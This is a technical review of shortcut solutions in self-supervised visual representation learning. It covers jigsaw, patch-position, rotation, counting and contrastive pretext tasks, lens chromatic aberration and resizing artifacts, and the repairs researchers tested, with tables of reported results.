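# Shortcut solutions to pretext tasks in self-supervised learning

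## Pretext tasks and what counts as a shortcut

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabeled data. A program generates the targets from the data itself. For example, it might hide a word in a sentence or rotate a photograph, and the network learns to predict the missing word or the rotation. These exercises are called pretext tasks. The answers aren't useful in themselves, because the program already has them. Researchers hope that a network that learns to do a pretext task well will also learn to represent things that are useful elsewhere, such as the objects in a photograph.

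That hope often fails because photographs, video and sound carry small regularities left by lenses, file formats and recording equipment, and some of these reveal the answer to the pretext task. A network can then score well while learning little about objects. Researchers call this a shortcut. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) dates the first discussion of the problem to *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015), which brought to images an idea that already worked for text. Language researchers had trained models to predict the words around a given word because they wanted the vector of numbers that the model learned for each word, not the predictions.

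### From a puzzle to an encoder

A jigsaw puzzle shows all the parts of the method. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (Noroozi and Favaro, 2016) uses a program that crops a 225-by-225-pixel window from a photograph, divides it into a three-by-three grid and takes a 64-by-64-pixel tile from each cell. The program picks one of 1,000 stored orderings at random, arranges the nine tiles in that order and records the ordering's number as the label. The network receives the shuffled tiles and outputs a probability for each of the 1,000 orderings. The program made about 90 million puzzles from 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 object categories, without using the categories.

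Most of the network converts one tile at a time into a vector. Only the last layers take all nine vectors together and identify the ordering. Noroozi and Favaro argued that a tile is easier to place if its vector encodes which part of an object the tile shows, so training on puzzles should produce vectors that describe object parts. After this training, they kept the weights of the part of the network that produces the vectors and trained it further to classify and detect objects.

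The encoder is the part of the network kept after pretext training, its output is the representation, and the later use is the downstream task. Researchers mostly compare encoders by linear evaluation, in which they freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its output with human labels, and report the classifier's accuracy on new images. A linear classifier can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, so high accuracy means that the encoder had already separated the categories. Low accuracy could mean that the information is missing, or that it is present in a form that cannot be extracted with a weighted sum.

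Contrastive learning uses a matching task instead of a puzzle. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two altered copies, called views, of every photograph in a batch by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and the views of all other photographs are negatives for that pair. Given one view, the network has to find its partner among the rest. Here too, researchers discard the last layers after training and keep the encoder.

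High accuracy on a pretext task does not reliably show that the encoder has learned good representations. When Chen and colleagues tested augmentations one at a time, the network could match views of the same image almost perfectly, but its representations were still poor.

### Three failures that share a name

The literature uses "trivial solution" and "shortcut solution" for at least three different failures, and they need different remedies.

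Doersch and colleagues were concerned with low-level cues. Their network is given two neighboring patches of a photograph and must predict which of eight positions the second occupies relative to the first. A line or texture that continues from one patch into the other is enough to determine the position without any knowledge of objects, and so are the faint color fringes that a lens produces (chromatic aberration). The researchers had already rejected another task, detecting images in which one patch had been replaced with a patch from a different image, because lighting and color statistics would suffice to solve it. A network that relies on such cues solves its pretext task, possibly on new images as well, so the failure only shows up on downstream tasks.

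Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, use the term "feature suppression" for a model that has several predictive features available but uses some and ignores the others. The features compete, and none of them has to be an artifact. In one of their test sets, images vary in color, shape and texture, with ten values of each. All three features help to tell images apart, yet an encoder may represent color well and shape badly. Formally, an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its outputs stays the same whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes the feature if the outputs for different values never overlap. Both conditions are strict, so many encoders will meet neither.

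A looser definition comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*. They first fix a list of target functions h of the input, and then measure how well a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs f can reproduce each one. With h and f both centered at zero, the error is

e = inf over a of E[(h(X) − a·f(X))²],

and the encoder exhibits suppression relative to the list if e is above zero for any target on it. This makes suppression a matter of degree and of choice. An encoder with d outputs can reproduce at most d linearly independent targets exactly, so a list with d + 1 of them will convict any encoder. The word means little until somebody says which features they wanted.

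Reliance on low-level cues and suppression of other features often have the same cause. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) makes the general point that a model trained to discriminate uses whichever feature lowers the loss most easily and need not represent the alternatives. But either can occur without the other. An encoder may pick up a lens artifact and still learn about objects, or it may drop texture in favor of shape when there is no artifact in the data.

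Collapse is a different failure, in which the encoder gives the same output for every input. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, call this an "undesired trivial solution". Their system, SimSiam, trains an encoder to give similar outputs for two views of one image and uses no negatives, so a constant output minimizes the loss. SimSiam avoids this with an operation called stop-gradient, which treats one of the two outputs as a fixed target during each update. When Chen and He removed only this operation, the loss quickly reached its minimum, the spread of the outputs across images fell to zero, and accuracy in linear evaluation on ImageNet was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. With stop-gradient, it was 67.7%. The zero spread is better evidence of collapse than the low accuracy because, as they note, a training run that diverges also gives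 chance accuracy.

A constant output does not solve a contrastive task, because every candidate then looks equally similar and the network can only guess. But a network can collapse even when doing so does not lower the loss. Doersch and colleagues found that early versions of their network got stuck with activations at zero, predicting all eight positions with equal probability. They fixed this with batch normalization, which forces activations to vary across examples.

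Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, describe collapse as a loss of structure that makes distinct inputs indistinguishable, and this loss can be partial. In dimensional collapse, the outputs vary but fill only a lower-dimensional part of the available space. *A theoretical framework for self-supervised contrastive learning for continuous dependent data* (2025) notes that SimCLR suffers from this despite using negatives. Wu and colleagues consider it related to feature suppression but distinct from it. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes an encoder whose output varies a good deal across inputs but is constant within each hidden category, so it lacks exactly the differences its downstream task needs. The training loss is the same whether or not the encoder keeps those differences, so it cannot be used to detect the problem. This case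 could fairly be called either partial collapse or extreme feature suppression.

An encoder that uses a shortcut still produces outputs that differ from image to image and encode the cue, so it has not collapsed. Shortcuts and collapse therefore need different remedies. Chen and He's two runs used the same augmentations (the random alterations that produce views), which did not prevent collapse in the run without stop-gradient.

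### A shortcut relative to what?

Noroozi and Favaro define shortcuts as solutions that suit the pretext task but not the target tasks. This matches how most people would use the word. But applying the definition requires knowing the target tasks, and a main attraction of self-supervised learning is that one encoder can serve uses that nobody had in mind when training it.

Minderer and colleagues therefore define a shortcut by the pretext task alone, as an easily learned feature that predicts the pretext label and lets the network stop learning once it has found that feature. Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero when the network already gives the right answer a probability close to one. The network then learns little more.

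A watermark can provide a shortcut in the rotation task from *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018). The network sees a photograph rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts the rotation. Gidaris and colleagues argued that these rotations leave no easily detectable traces for a network to exploit, because they are made by flipping and transposing the pixel grid. That may be true of the rotation itself, but a watermark already in the photograph has lettering that shows which way is up.

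The watermark is useless for naming the objects in the photograph, but it is the only thing that matters for a program that searches the web for watermarked pictures. Minderer and colleagues conclude more generally that, for any candidate shortcut, one can think of a downstream task that depends on it. They also found that the eyes of dogs are an easy solution to the rotation task. The eyes count as a shortcut under their definition, even though they are plainly useful for recognizing dogs.

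Used this way, "shortcut" describes how a network solved its task without implying that anything went wrong. Harm has to be measured downstream, and the usual test is object classification, so in most of this literature a "harmful" shortcut is one that makes object classification worse. The definition's weakness is that "easily learned" has no threshold and depends on the architecture and the data. It is still the better definition for training a general-purpose encoder, because it does not assume that deleting the feature is safe. Minderer and colleagues took this into account themselves. They trained a second network to remove shortcuts from images, then gave the downstream classifier features from both the altered and the unaltered image.

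### How little a cue has to carry

If a program picks the answer uniformly at random from K possibilities, the answer holds log₂ K bits of information, so a cue never needs to provide more than that. For the tasks described so far, log₂ K is small.

| Pretext task | Possible answers | Bits in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by multiples of 90 degrees | 4 | 2 |
| Relative position of two patches | 8 | 3 |
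| Jigsaw with 1,000 stored orderings | 1,000 | about 10 |
| SimCLR, batch of 4,096 photographs | 8,191 | about 13 |

Suppose that a photo agency prints its logo in the bottom right corner of every picture. After the program rotates a picture, the logo sits in one of four corners. That corner identifies the rotation, so two bits of information are enough to solve the task. In the patch task, the two patches of 96 by 96 pixels together hold 442,368 bits of raw color values, but the answer requires only three bits.

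A cue can also be worth learning when it reveals only part of the answer. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for pretext tasks, blind guessing among K equally likely answers gives a loss of log₂ K bits per example, and a cue that carries I bits about the answer lowers the minimum loss to log₂ K − I. In the patch task, for example, a cue might show only whether the second patch lies above, below or level with the first. Three of the eight positions are above, three below and two level, so the cue carries about 1.56 of the 3 bits. A network that used only this cue and guessed within the row would be right 37.5% of the time. Doersch and colleagues' trained network scored 38.4% on photographs from a separate dataset, where chance is 12.5%. They had taken steps against the cues they knew of, and the similar score is not evidence that their network used such a cue, but accuracy alone cannot rule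 it out.

The contrastive figure comes from a batch of 4,096 photographs, which gives 8,192 views. For each view, the model has to pick out its partner from the 8,191 others, and log₂ 8,191 is almost exactly 13. In practice a cue needs somewhat more than 13 bits to identify every partner, because some photographs will have the same value by chance. If every photograph carried a random tag of b bits that survived in both views, a given photograph would share its tag with an average of 4,095/2ᵇ others in the batch, which is about 0.5 at 13 bits and 0.004 at 20.

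In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) trained contrastive encoders on images with random bits attached as extra channels, identical in both views of an image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 added bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the color channels completely. The true number is even lower, because some images received the same bits by chance.

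Adding bits to a pretext task does not always improve the features it produces. Gidaris and colleagues varied the number of rotations and trained a classifier on the resulting CIFAR-10 features. Accuracy was 87.46% or 85.52% with two rotations (one bit), depending on which two, 89.06% with four, and 88.51% with eight, so the third bit did not help. In contrastive learning, every further bit also doubles the number of candidates. Chen, Luo and Li calculate that 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most datasets.

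## Patch position and chromatic aberration, 2015 to 2018

Doersch and colleagues knew that low-level cues could supply the three bits their patch task requires, and they designed the task to block the cues they could foresee. They did not foresee that color fringes from the camera lens, known as chromatic aberration, would show where in a photograph a patch came from. Over the next few years, researchers tried several ways of removing the fringes without losing too much color. There is good evidence that networks can use this cue, but the evidence that it does much harm to the encoder is weaker than the amount of work on it suggests.

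### The task and its safeguards

Doersch and colleagues resized each ImageNet photograph to between 150,000 and 450,000 pixels and took patches of 96 by 96 pixels from a grid, so that each patch had up to eight neighbors to pair with. As in the jigsaw network, most layers processed one patch at a time, and only the last few combined the two patches. They expected most of the learning to happen in the single-patch layers, which they wanted to keep.

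If neighboring patches touched, a network could match the pixels along the shared border. The program therefore left a gap of 48 pixels, half the width of a patch. But a horizon or the edge of a table could cross the gap and reappear at the same height in the patch beside it. The program therefore also moved each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels in each direction, so a horizontal line could reappear up to 14 pixels too high or too low.

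Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, doubted that the random shifts achieved much. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it can recognize two halves of a line whatever their offset. The shifts also obscure the true distance between features such as an animal's head and its feet. When they moved both patches by the same amount instead, average accuracy on downstream bird and car classification rose from 72.55% to 73.06%. The gain is small, but it suggests that independent shifts aren't essential.

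### How a lens marks each patch

Doersch and colleagues found the lens cue in early checks of what their network had learned. They computed a patch's vector and looked for the patches with the most similar vectors, hoping to find the same kind of object. For some patches, the closest matches instead came from the same location in other photographs, regardless of what those photographs showed. The matching patches had similar chromatic aberration.

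Glass bends each wavelength of light by a different amount, so a simple lens magnifies each color slightly differently. Van Hoorick and Vondrick explain in *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) that a common correction, the achromatic doublet, aligns two colors, such as red and blue. Green still forms a slightly smaller image around the optical center, so edges in the photograph show green or magenta (red plus blue) fringes.

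Suppose that the green image is smaller by a fraction ε. A point at position p, measured from the optical center, appears in green at (1 − ε)p, so green is displaced from magenta by

d = −εp.

The displacement points toward the center and grows in proportion to the distance from it. If ε were 0.002, a point 300 pixels from the center would shift by 0.6 pixels. In a patch from the upper left of the photograph, green lies slightly below and to the right of magenta. A network that detects this shift can tell roughly where in the photograph the patch came from. If ε were known, the exact position would be p = −d/ε.

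Once a network can place each patch on the lens, it can get the relative position by subtraction:

p₂ − p₁ = (d₁ − d₂)/ε.

ε varies between lenses and is close to zero in good ones, but it is the same for both patches because they come from the same photograph. Telling left from right or above from below doesn't require knowing ε, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the signs. The gap and the random shifts don't prevent this shortcut, because the fringes lie inside each patch.

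### Can a network find a patch's place in the photograph?

To demonstrate the effect, Doersch and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a single patch. Its overall accuracy was not very high, but for the top 10% of images, the root-mean-square error was .255, compared with .371 for always guessing the center. Removing the color difference between green and magenta raised the error on the top 10% to .321.

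The network's squared error on these images was about 53% lower than that of the center guess, and 25% lower after the color treatment. The treatment therefore removed about half of that reduction in error.

Looking at a selected group makes sense because only some photographs have strong aberration, and an average over all of them would hide the effect. But selecting images by their low error makes any predictor look better, even one that has learned nothing. Suppose a program always guesses the center of a square image, and the test patches are placed uniformly and independently at random. The program will do well on images whose patches happen to lie near the middle. Its error on the best 10% of images would be about 13% below its overall error with 20 patches per image, and about 3.5% below with 256.

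Doersch and colleagues do not report how many patches per image they used in this test, or whether they calculated the .371 on the same 10% of images. The error after color treatment, .321, is 13% below .371, and luck in selecting the images could account for the whole difference if they used around 20 patches per image. The error before treatment, .255, is 31% below .371, which luck alone would produce only with about four patches per image. If they selected the images once, using the untreated network's results, some of the rise from .255 to .321 occurred only because those images had low errors partly by luck in the first test.

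Van Hoorick and Vondrick provide better evidence, because they manipulated the cue directly. They trained a network on about 700,000 Flickr photographs to place a 96-pixel patch in one of the 16 cells of a four-by-four grid. On unselected images, it was right about 21% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. When they shrank the green channel of the test photographs slightly further, accuracy rose considerably. Shrinking it too far stopped helping, presumably because the photographs no longer looked like those in training. Shrinking the red or blue channel instead had the opposite effect, as expected if the network compares green with the other two.

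They also found that accuracy rose when they kept only the predictions the network was most confident in. Selecting by confidence is fairer than selecting by error, because confidence can be computed without knowing the right answer. The confident predictions mostly came from patches with a lot of texture and often visible fringes, while the network was uncertain about smooth or blurry patches. This fits the optics, since a shift between color channels is visible only at an edge.

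Van Hoorick and Vondrick's results also help to explain why an error of .321 is still below chance. When they removed all color from the test photographs, their network was still right 15% of the time. Some of the remaining information comes from vignetting, the darkening of a photograph toward its corners, and strengthening it artificially made patches easier to place. They attribute much of the rest to photographers' habits, such as putting faces in the middle and holding the camera upright. None of this depends on a shift between green and magenta, so removing that shift should not bring the error back to chance. The 15% may understate the remaining information, because the network was trained on color photographs rather than gray ones.

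Doersch and colleagues overstated the case for most photographs when they wrote that the relative task becomes trivial once a network has learned absolute location. If patches fall evenly over a square, a center-guess error of .371 means that the square has sides of .91. The error of .255 on the best tenth of images is 28% of that, or roughly 130 pixels in a photograph of 550 by 550 pixels. The centers of neighboring patches are 144 pixels apart, so even on these images the typical error was nearly as large as the step from one patch to the next. A network that compares two patches could do better, since some errors would affect both patches equally and cancel. Still, the cue seems to help with only some pairs.

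### Projection and color dropping

Doersch and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, projection, removes the green-magenta component of every pixel. They take the direction a = [−1, 2, −1] in red, green and blue, which runs from magenta to green, and multiply each pixel by

B = I − aᵀa/(aaᵀ).

Here aaᵀ = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the rows of B are (5, 2, −1)/6, (2, 2, 2)/6 and (−1, 2, 5)/6. Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes the middle column, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is a dark gray. Magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes the sum of the outer columns, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is a lighter gray. White stays white. Red becomes (5/6, 1/3, −1/6), which is far from gray, so the network can still tell red from blue.

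The projection removes the color of the fringes but does not realign the channels. At an edge from black to white where green is one pixel out of place, the projected brightness goes 0, 1/3, 1 if green starts first and 0, 2/3, 1 if magenta does. The gray values therefore still contain the direction of the shift, although it is much fainter and easy to confuse with ordinary blur. Converting a photograph to grayscale by averaging its channels leaves the same trace.

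The other repair, color dropping, is more drastic. For each patch, the program keeps one randomly chosen color channel and replaces the other two with noise whose standard deviation is about a hundredth of the remaining channel's. This removes the misalignment between channels that served as the cue, but it also removes combinations of colors, such as a red breast against a brown wing.

After pretraining, Doersch and colleagues trained the networks further to detect objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes. Projection reached a mean average precision (higher is better) of 45.7 and color dropping 46.3, compared with 39.8 for the same architecture trained from scratch and 54.2 for a standard network pretrained with ImageNet's labels. They did not report a detection score for a network pretrained on untreated color, so the gain of about six points over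 training from scratch shows that patch prediction is useful, but not that either repair was necessary.

### Gray images and mixed training

Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro (2017), in *Representation Learning by Learning to Count*, ran into aberration in a different task. Their network produces a vector for a whole photograph, reduced to half size, and one for each of its four quarters, and the four vectors have to add up to the first. The intention is that the network learns to count things, since the objects in the quarters should add up to those in the whole. But if it can distinguish a quarter from a whole, it can satisfy the rule with texture or color statistics by dividing them by four whenever the input is a quarter. Aberration makes the distinction possible because it runs diagonally across a quarter and outward from the center of a whole photograph. (So do traces of the resizing method,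 which needed a repair of their own.)

Noroozi and colleagues used the central part of each photograph, where aberration is weakest, and trained on gray images 67% of the time and color images 33%. In each example, the whole image and its quarters were either all gray or all in color. Detection on PASCAL VOC 2007 was 48.2 with color only, 50.4 with gray only and 51.4 with the mixture. Unlike the 2015 results, these include an untreated condition, and the mixture appears to add about three points. However, gray images also make it harder to use color statistics as a shortcut, so the gain may not be due to aberration alone. Noroozi and colleagues noted that the mixture, which left color fringes in a third of the training images, did not completely solve the problem.

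Doersch and Zisserman (2017), in *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning*, switched from color dropping to grayscale for another reason. They wanted to train one network on several pretext tasks, including patch position and colorization, in which the network predicts the colors of a grayscale photograph. Color dropping made the patch task's inputs look very different from those of the other tasks. The network had to handle both kinds of input, and it could also use the difference to identify the task and represent only what that task required. They therefore gave the patch task the same inputs as colorization by converting each image to Lab, a color space with one channel for lightness (L) and two for color (a and b), discarding a and b, and copying L three times.

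As a control, Doersch and Zisserman replaced the noise with copies of the gray channel in the patch task alone, where they expected no benefit because there was no other task to match. With the encoder frozen, the classifier's top five guesses included the right category for 62.33% of ImageNet photographs, up from 59.21%. On PASCAL detection, where they retrained the whole network, the score fell from 66.75 to 66.15. Both versions hide aberration, so the three-point gain on ImageNet must come from something else. They attribute it to replacing the noise. Filling two-thirds of the input with noise apparently hurt performance, at least with a frozen encoder.

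### Blurring the color

Mundhenk and colleagues objected to all repairs that withhold color, because they prevent the network from learning patterns that combine colors. They also criticized Noroozi and Favaro's method for jigsaw puzzles, which shifts the color channels by small random amounts, and compared it to blurring the image. Their alternative, chroma blurring, blurs only the color. They convert the photograph to Lab, leave the lightness channel unchanged and replace each value in a and b with the average over a 13-by-13-pixel square. This spreads a vertical fringe one pixel wide over 13 columns at one-thirteenth of its strength, while a large red area stays red except near its borders. People see fine color detail poorly and often can't tell the result from the original.

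They tested the repairs on 200 species of birds and on models of cars. They chose birds because color pattern is one of the main ways to identify a species, so a repair that damages color should do badly there. Their appendix includes the comparison that the 2015 experiments lacked. The table gives classification accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The networks in the last two columns also have all the other main improvements, such as a third patch and more patch arrangements.

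| Color treatment in pretraining | Birds | Cars | Birds, improved task | Cars, improved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.04 | 80.21 | 68.23 | 83.70 |
| Color dropping | 62.36 | 79.70 | 65.73 | 82.94 |
| Chroma blurring | 65.17 | 80.95 | 68.42 | 83.58 |

Color dropping was worse than leaving color untreated in every column of the results. On birds it lowered the score by 2.68 points, about 30% of the gain from pretraining on untreated color over training from scratch (56.20%). Mundhenk and colleagues were puzzled that it did not help with cars either, where color matters less. Chroma blurring was better than no treatment by an average of 0.44 points with the simpler task and 0.04 points with the improved one, though the second difference is too small to be meaningful.

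Chroma blurring shows a larger gain in their main results, raising the average for birds and cars from 71.09% to 72.55% over a baseline that uses color dropping. Judging by the table, nearly four-fifths of blurring's advantage over dropping comes from restoring color to the network's input, and the rest from removing the fringes.

They suspect that the benefit vanished in the improved task because that task also rotates photographs and requires the network to identify both the rotation and the arrangement of the patches. Fringes point toward or away from the center however a photograph is rotated. A network that relied only on them could find the arrangement but would have to guess the rotation, and would be wrong half the time with two rotations and three-quarters of the time with four. Rotating photographs without requiring the network to identify the rotation brought no gain on average.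 This does not prove that the rotation labels work by reducing reliance on the fringes, since predicting rotation also helps a network learn about objects.

In networks trained with rotation but without chroma blurring, some first-layer filters still responded to aberration, which suggests that these networks were still using the cue. With chroma blurring, no filters did. Yet the two kinds of network classified birds and cars about equally well, so an encoder can evidently learn to detect aberration and remain just as useful for recognizing objects. However, Mundhenk and colleagues retrained the encoder for these tests, which may have repaired damage that a linear evaluation would reveal.

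### Position prediction with vision transformers

Position prediction returned in the 2020s with a different kind of network, the vision transformer, which divides an image into small adjoining patches and processes them together. Usually a code is added to each patch to mark its position. In *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy* (2022), Zhai, Jaitly and colleagues left out these codes and trained the model to predict each patch's position. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each patch has 196 possible positions.

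These patches have no gaps between them and no random shifts. When the model could use all of them, it placed them almost perfectly, even in photographs it had not trained on. Zhai and colleagues made the task harder by letting the model use only a random subset of the patches as context, a quarter of them for ImageNet. *DropPos* (2023) takes a similar approach, removing 75% of the patches and then hiding the positions of 75% of those that remain. In its ablation, removing 75% of the patches instead of leaving them all visible raised average precision in object detection on the COCO photo dataset from 34.10 to 42.14. ImageNet accuracy after further training rose only from 81.94% to 82.96%.

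Hiding patches, like the 48-pixel gap, makes it harder to follow an edge from one patch to the next. It does not remove chromatic aberration, which is present inside every remaining patch. Aberration is, if anything, a more useful cue when most patches are hidden, because it can be detected without neighboring patches. Zhai and colleagues also used RandAugment, a set of random distortions, in pretraining, but its geometric distortions move the three color channels together and leave their misalignment in place.

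The cue may be weaker in these models. In a photograph reduced to 224 pixels, every point is within about 160 pixels of the center, so the shift would be at most about 0.3 pixels if ε is 0.002. A 16-pixel patch also has only 1/36 as many pixels as a 96-pixel patch, which makes the shift harder to detect. But a transformer can combine faint evidence from dozens of patches taken through the same lens.

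Zhai and colleagues conclude from the high accuracy that the patches alone contain enough information to recover their positions, which is true whether the information comes from objects or from the lens. Their model also does well downstream, reaching 83.0% on ImageNet after further training, compared with 81.8% for the same architecture trained only with labels. So there is no strong reason to think that position prediction with transformers needs a color repair, though the need has not been ruled out. Resizing the green channel in the test photographs, as Van Hoorick and Vondrick did, would be an easy way to test whether these models use the lens cue.

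## Jigsaws, counting and rotation: repairs made by hand, 2016 to 2019

Lens fringes were only one of the shortcuts that researchers had to remove by hand. Between 2016 and 2018 they proposed several new pretext tasks for images, and most of these had shortcuts of their own. The images were prepared differently for each task, so the repairs differed too. Experiments with these repairs also raised a measurement problem, because a network can get better at its pretext task while its encoder gets worse.

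### Jigsaw puzzles

As in the patch task, a network can solve jigsaw puzzles by matching lines and colors at the edges of the tiles. The most direct design would stack all nine tiles into one input with 27 color channels, but Noroozi and Favaro found that such a network tends to compare textures across tiles, so they kept the tiles separate until the last layers. This lowered accuracy only slightly. When they trained the tile-by-tile network on ImageNet's labels instead of puzzles, it reached 57.1% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for AlexNet, the standard network it was based on, which has more than twice as many parameters.

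The last layers can still match edges if the tiles' vectors record them, so Noroozi and Favaro also left gaps between tiles, as Doersch and colleagues had between patches. They took each 64-pixel tile from a random place inside a larger cell. With 75-pixel cells, the gap averages 11 pixels but is sometimes zero. They describe using 85-pixel cells and a 21-pixel gap when they tested the repairs.

Neighboring tiles also tend to have similar brightness and contrast, so a network could arrange them by these statistics alone. To prevent this, the program shifts and rescales the pixel values of every tile to the same mean and standard deviation. One of its measures against chromatic aberration is color jitter, which moves the color channels of each tile by up to two pixels.

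A less obvious shortcut arises if the program makes only one puzzle from each photograph. A tile showing a dog's ear would then appear in the same place in the shuffled grid every time the network saw it. The network could memorize a place for each tile without comparing it to the others. If Lᵢ is the place of tile i and Fᵢ its vector, the prediction would split into nine separate ones:

p(L₁, …, L₉ | F₁, …, F₉) = p(L₁ | F₁) × … × p(L₉ | F₉).

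If each photograph were made into only one puzzle, each tile's vector would only have to encode an arbitrary place in the grid. Noroozi and Favaro avoided this by making an average of 69 puzzles from each photograph, with orderings that differed as much as possible. A tile showing an ear, for example, then turns up all over the grid, so its appearance alone no longer predicts its position.

### What each repair was worth

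Noroozi and Favaro removed three of the repairs one at a time and measured both puzzle accuracy and object detection on PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Repair removed | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Detection (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between tiles | 98 | 47.7 |
| Normalization of each tile | 90 | 43.5 |
| Color jitter | 89 | 51.1 |
| None | 88 | 52.6 |

Removing any of the repairs made the network better at jigsaw puzzles but worse at object detection. Without the gap between tiles, it failed on 2% of puzzles instead of 12%, but its detection score fell by 4.9 points.

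The rise in puzzle accuracy is a poor guide to the harm to detection, though. Removing normalization raised puzzle accuracy by only two points but lowered detection by 9.1 points, to 43.5. Noroozi and colleagues list 43.4 for a network that starts from random weights, so an encoder that solved 90% of its puzzles was apparently no better for detection than an untrained one. Some of this loss may have another cause, because normalizing inputs often helps training in general. The 1.5-point difference for color jitter is harder to interpret, because the table gives one result per condition and doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

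Noroozi and Favaro also varied the set of orderings the network chose from. They measured how much two orderings differed by Hamming distance, the number of places that hold different tiles. With 1,000 orderings that differed in about four places on average, the network solved 54% of puzzles and reached 50.2 in detection. With 1,000 orderings that differed in eight places on average, the figures were 71% and 53.2. Both improved because the task had become less ambiguous. If two orderings differ only by a swap of two tiles of blue sky, knowledge about objects can't help the network tell them apart.

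Reducing the number of orderings to ten raised puzzle accuracy to 97% but lowered detection to 49.2, and reducing it to six gave 99% and 49.7. In the set of six, no two orderings put the same tile in the same place, so a network that recognizes one tile can identify the ordering without using the other eight. Across all 11 sets they tested, the correlation between puzzle accuracy and detection was about −0.1. They concluded that "a good self-supervised task is neither simple nor ambiguous." Puzzle accuracy can't be used to identify such a task, because it rises both when a task becomes less ambiguous and when it becomes too simple.

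Features learned for recognizing objects are enough to solve most jigsaw puzzles. Noroozi and Favaro took a network trained on ImageNet's labels, froze its first four layers and retrained the rest on puzzles. It solved 83% of them, compared with 88% for a network trained only on puzzles. This doesn't mean that a network has to learn such features, since the 98% accuracy without gaps between tiles shows that edges work even better.

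### Counting and the traces of resizing

In the counting task, where the vectors for a photograph's four quarters must add up to the vector for the whole, color statistics offer a shortcut to any network that can tell a quarter from a whole. If hist(z) is a histogram giving the share of pixels in image z that have each color, the shortcut is

φ(z) = hist(z)/4 if z is a quarter, and φ(z) = hist(z) if z is a whole photograph.

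The four quarter-histograms then add up to the histogram of the whole photograph. The training loss also requires different photographs to have different vectors, but this doesn't block the shortcut, because their histograms usually differ.

The network could use traces of resizing to tell the two kinds of input apart. The program shrinks the whole photograph to half its width and height, so that it has as many pixels as each quarter, but cuts out the quarters without shrinking them. Shrinking an image means computing each new pixel from several old ones. The common methods (bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos and area) weight the old pixels differently, and each leaves slight traces in the result. Noroozi and colleagues therefore had the program choose one of the four at random at every training step.

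To check whether networks had learned the traces, they trained a separate network with each shrinking method and tested it on photographs shrunk with all four. They measured error as the squared difference between the vector for the whole image and the sum of the vectors for its quarters, divided by the average squared length of the whole-image vector. A network trained with Lanczos had an error of 0.19 on Lanczos images and 0.31 on bicubic ones, but about 1.02 on bilinear and area images. Since the photographs were the same in each test, the network must have been sensitive to how they were shrunk. The network trained on the random mixture had errors between 0.29 and 0.37 on all four methods.

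The next table sets each network's error on the kind of resizing it was trained with beside its detection score.

| Resizing method in training | Counting error | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Lanczos | 0.19 | 47.3 |
| Bicubic | 0.25 | 48.9 |
| Area | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| Bilinear | 0.33 | 48.4 |
| Random mixture | 0.34 | 51.4 |

The network with the lowest counting error had the worst detection score, and the one with the highest error had the best. The pattern is less regular among the other three, and five networks is a small sample, but the result agrees with the jigsaw experiments.

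It is less clear that choosing randomly among the four methods removed the shortcut, and the cross-test can't show that the network stopped distinguishing quarters from shrunken whole images. The shortcut only requires the network to detect that an image has been shrunk, by any method, and all four methods might leave a common trace that the quarters lack. The random choice does make the shrunken images more varied and the shortcut presumably harder to learn, and a gain of 2.2 points over the best single method is reason enough to use it.

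### Rotation

Gidaris and colleagues chose their task partly to avoid this kind of trace. They decided against asking a network to recognize changes of scale or aspect ratio because resizing the images would leave traces the network could detect. A quarter turn, made by flipping and transposing the image, moves pixels without changing their values, so it needs no interpolation, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) points out.

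After a turn of 45 degrees, by contrast, most of the new pixels fall between old ones. The program has to blend neighboring values, which blurs the image slightly, and the turned square leaves empty corners in the frame. When Gidaris and colleagues tested eight rotations, they cropped out these corners, which would have revealed the angle, but they suspected that other traces remained. If a network could detect the blur, it could separate the four diagonal rotations from the other four without using the photograph's content. That would supply one bit, which is all that the task gains by going from four rotations to eight. This could be why the extra rotations didn't improve the encoder, although Gidaris and colleagues also suggest that rotations 45 degrees apart are too hard to distinguish.

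Quarter turns add no artifacts to an image, but the network can use anything in the photograph that has a usual direction. The task depends on people mostly photographing objects upright, which gives the network a reason to learn what a standing dog looks like. But the network can also use the sky, which is usually at the top, or the lettering in a watermark, which is usually upright. Round objects pose the opposite problem because they look much the same at every angle. *Multi-Modal Deep Clustering* (2019), which added rotation prediction to another method, used it on every dataset except MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

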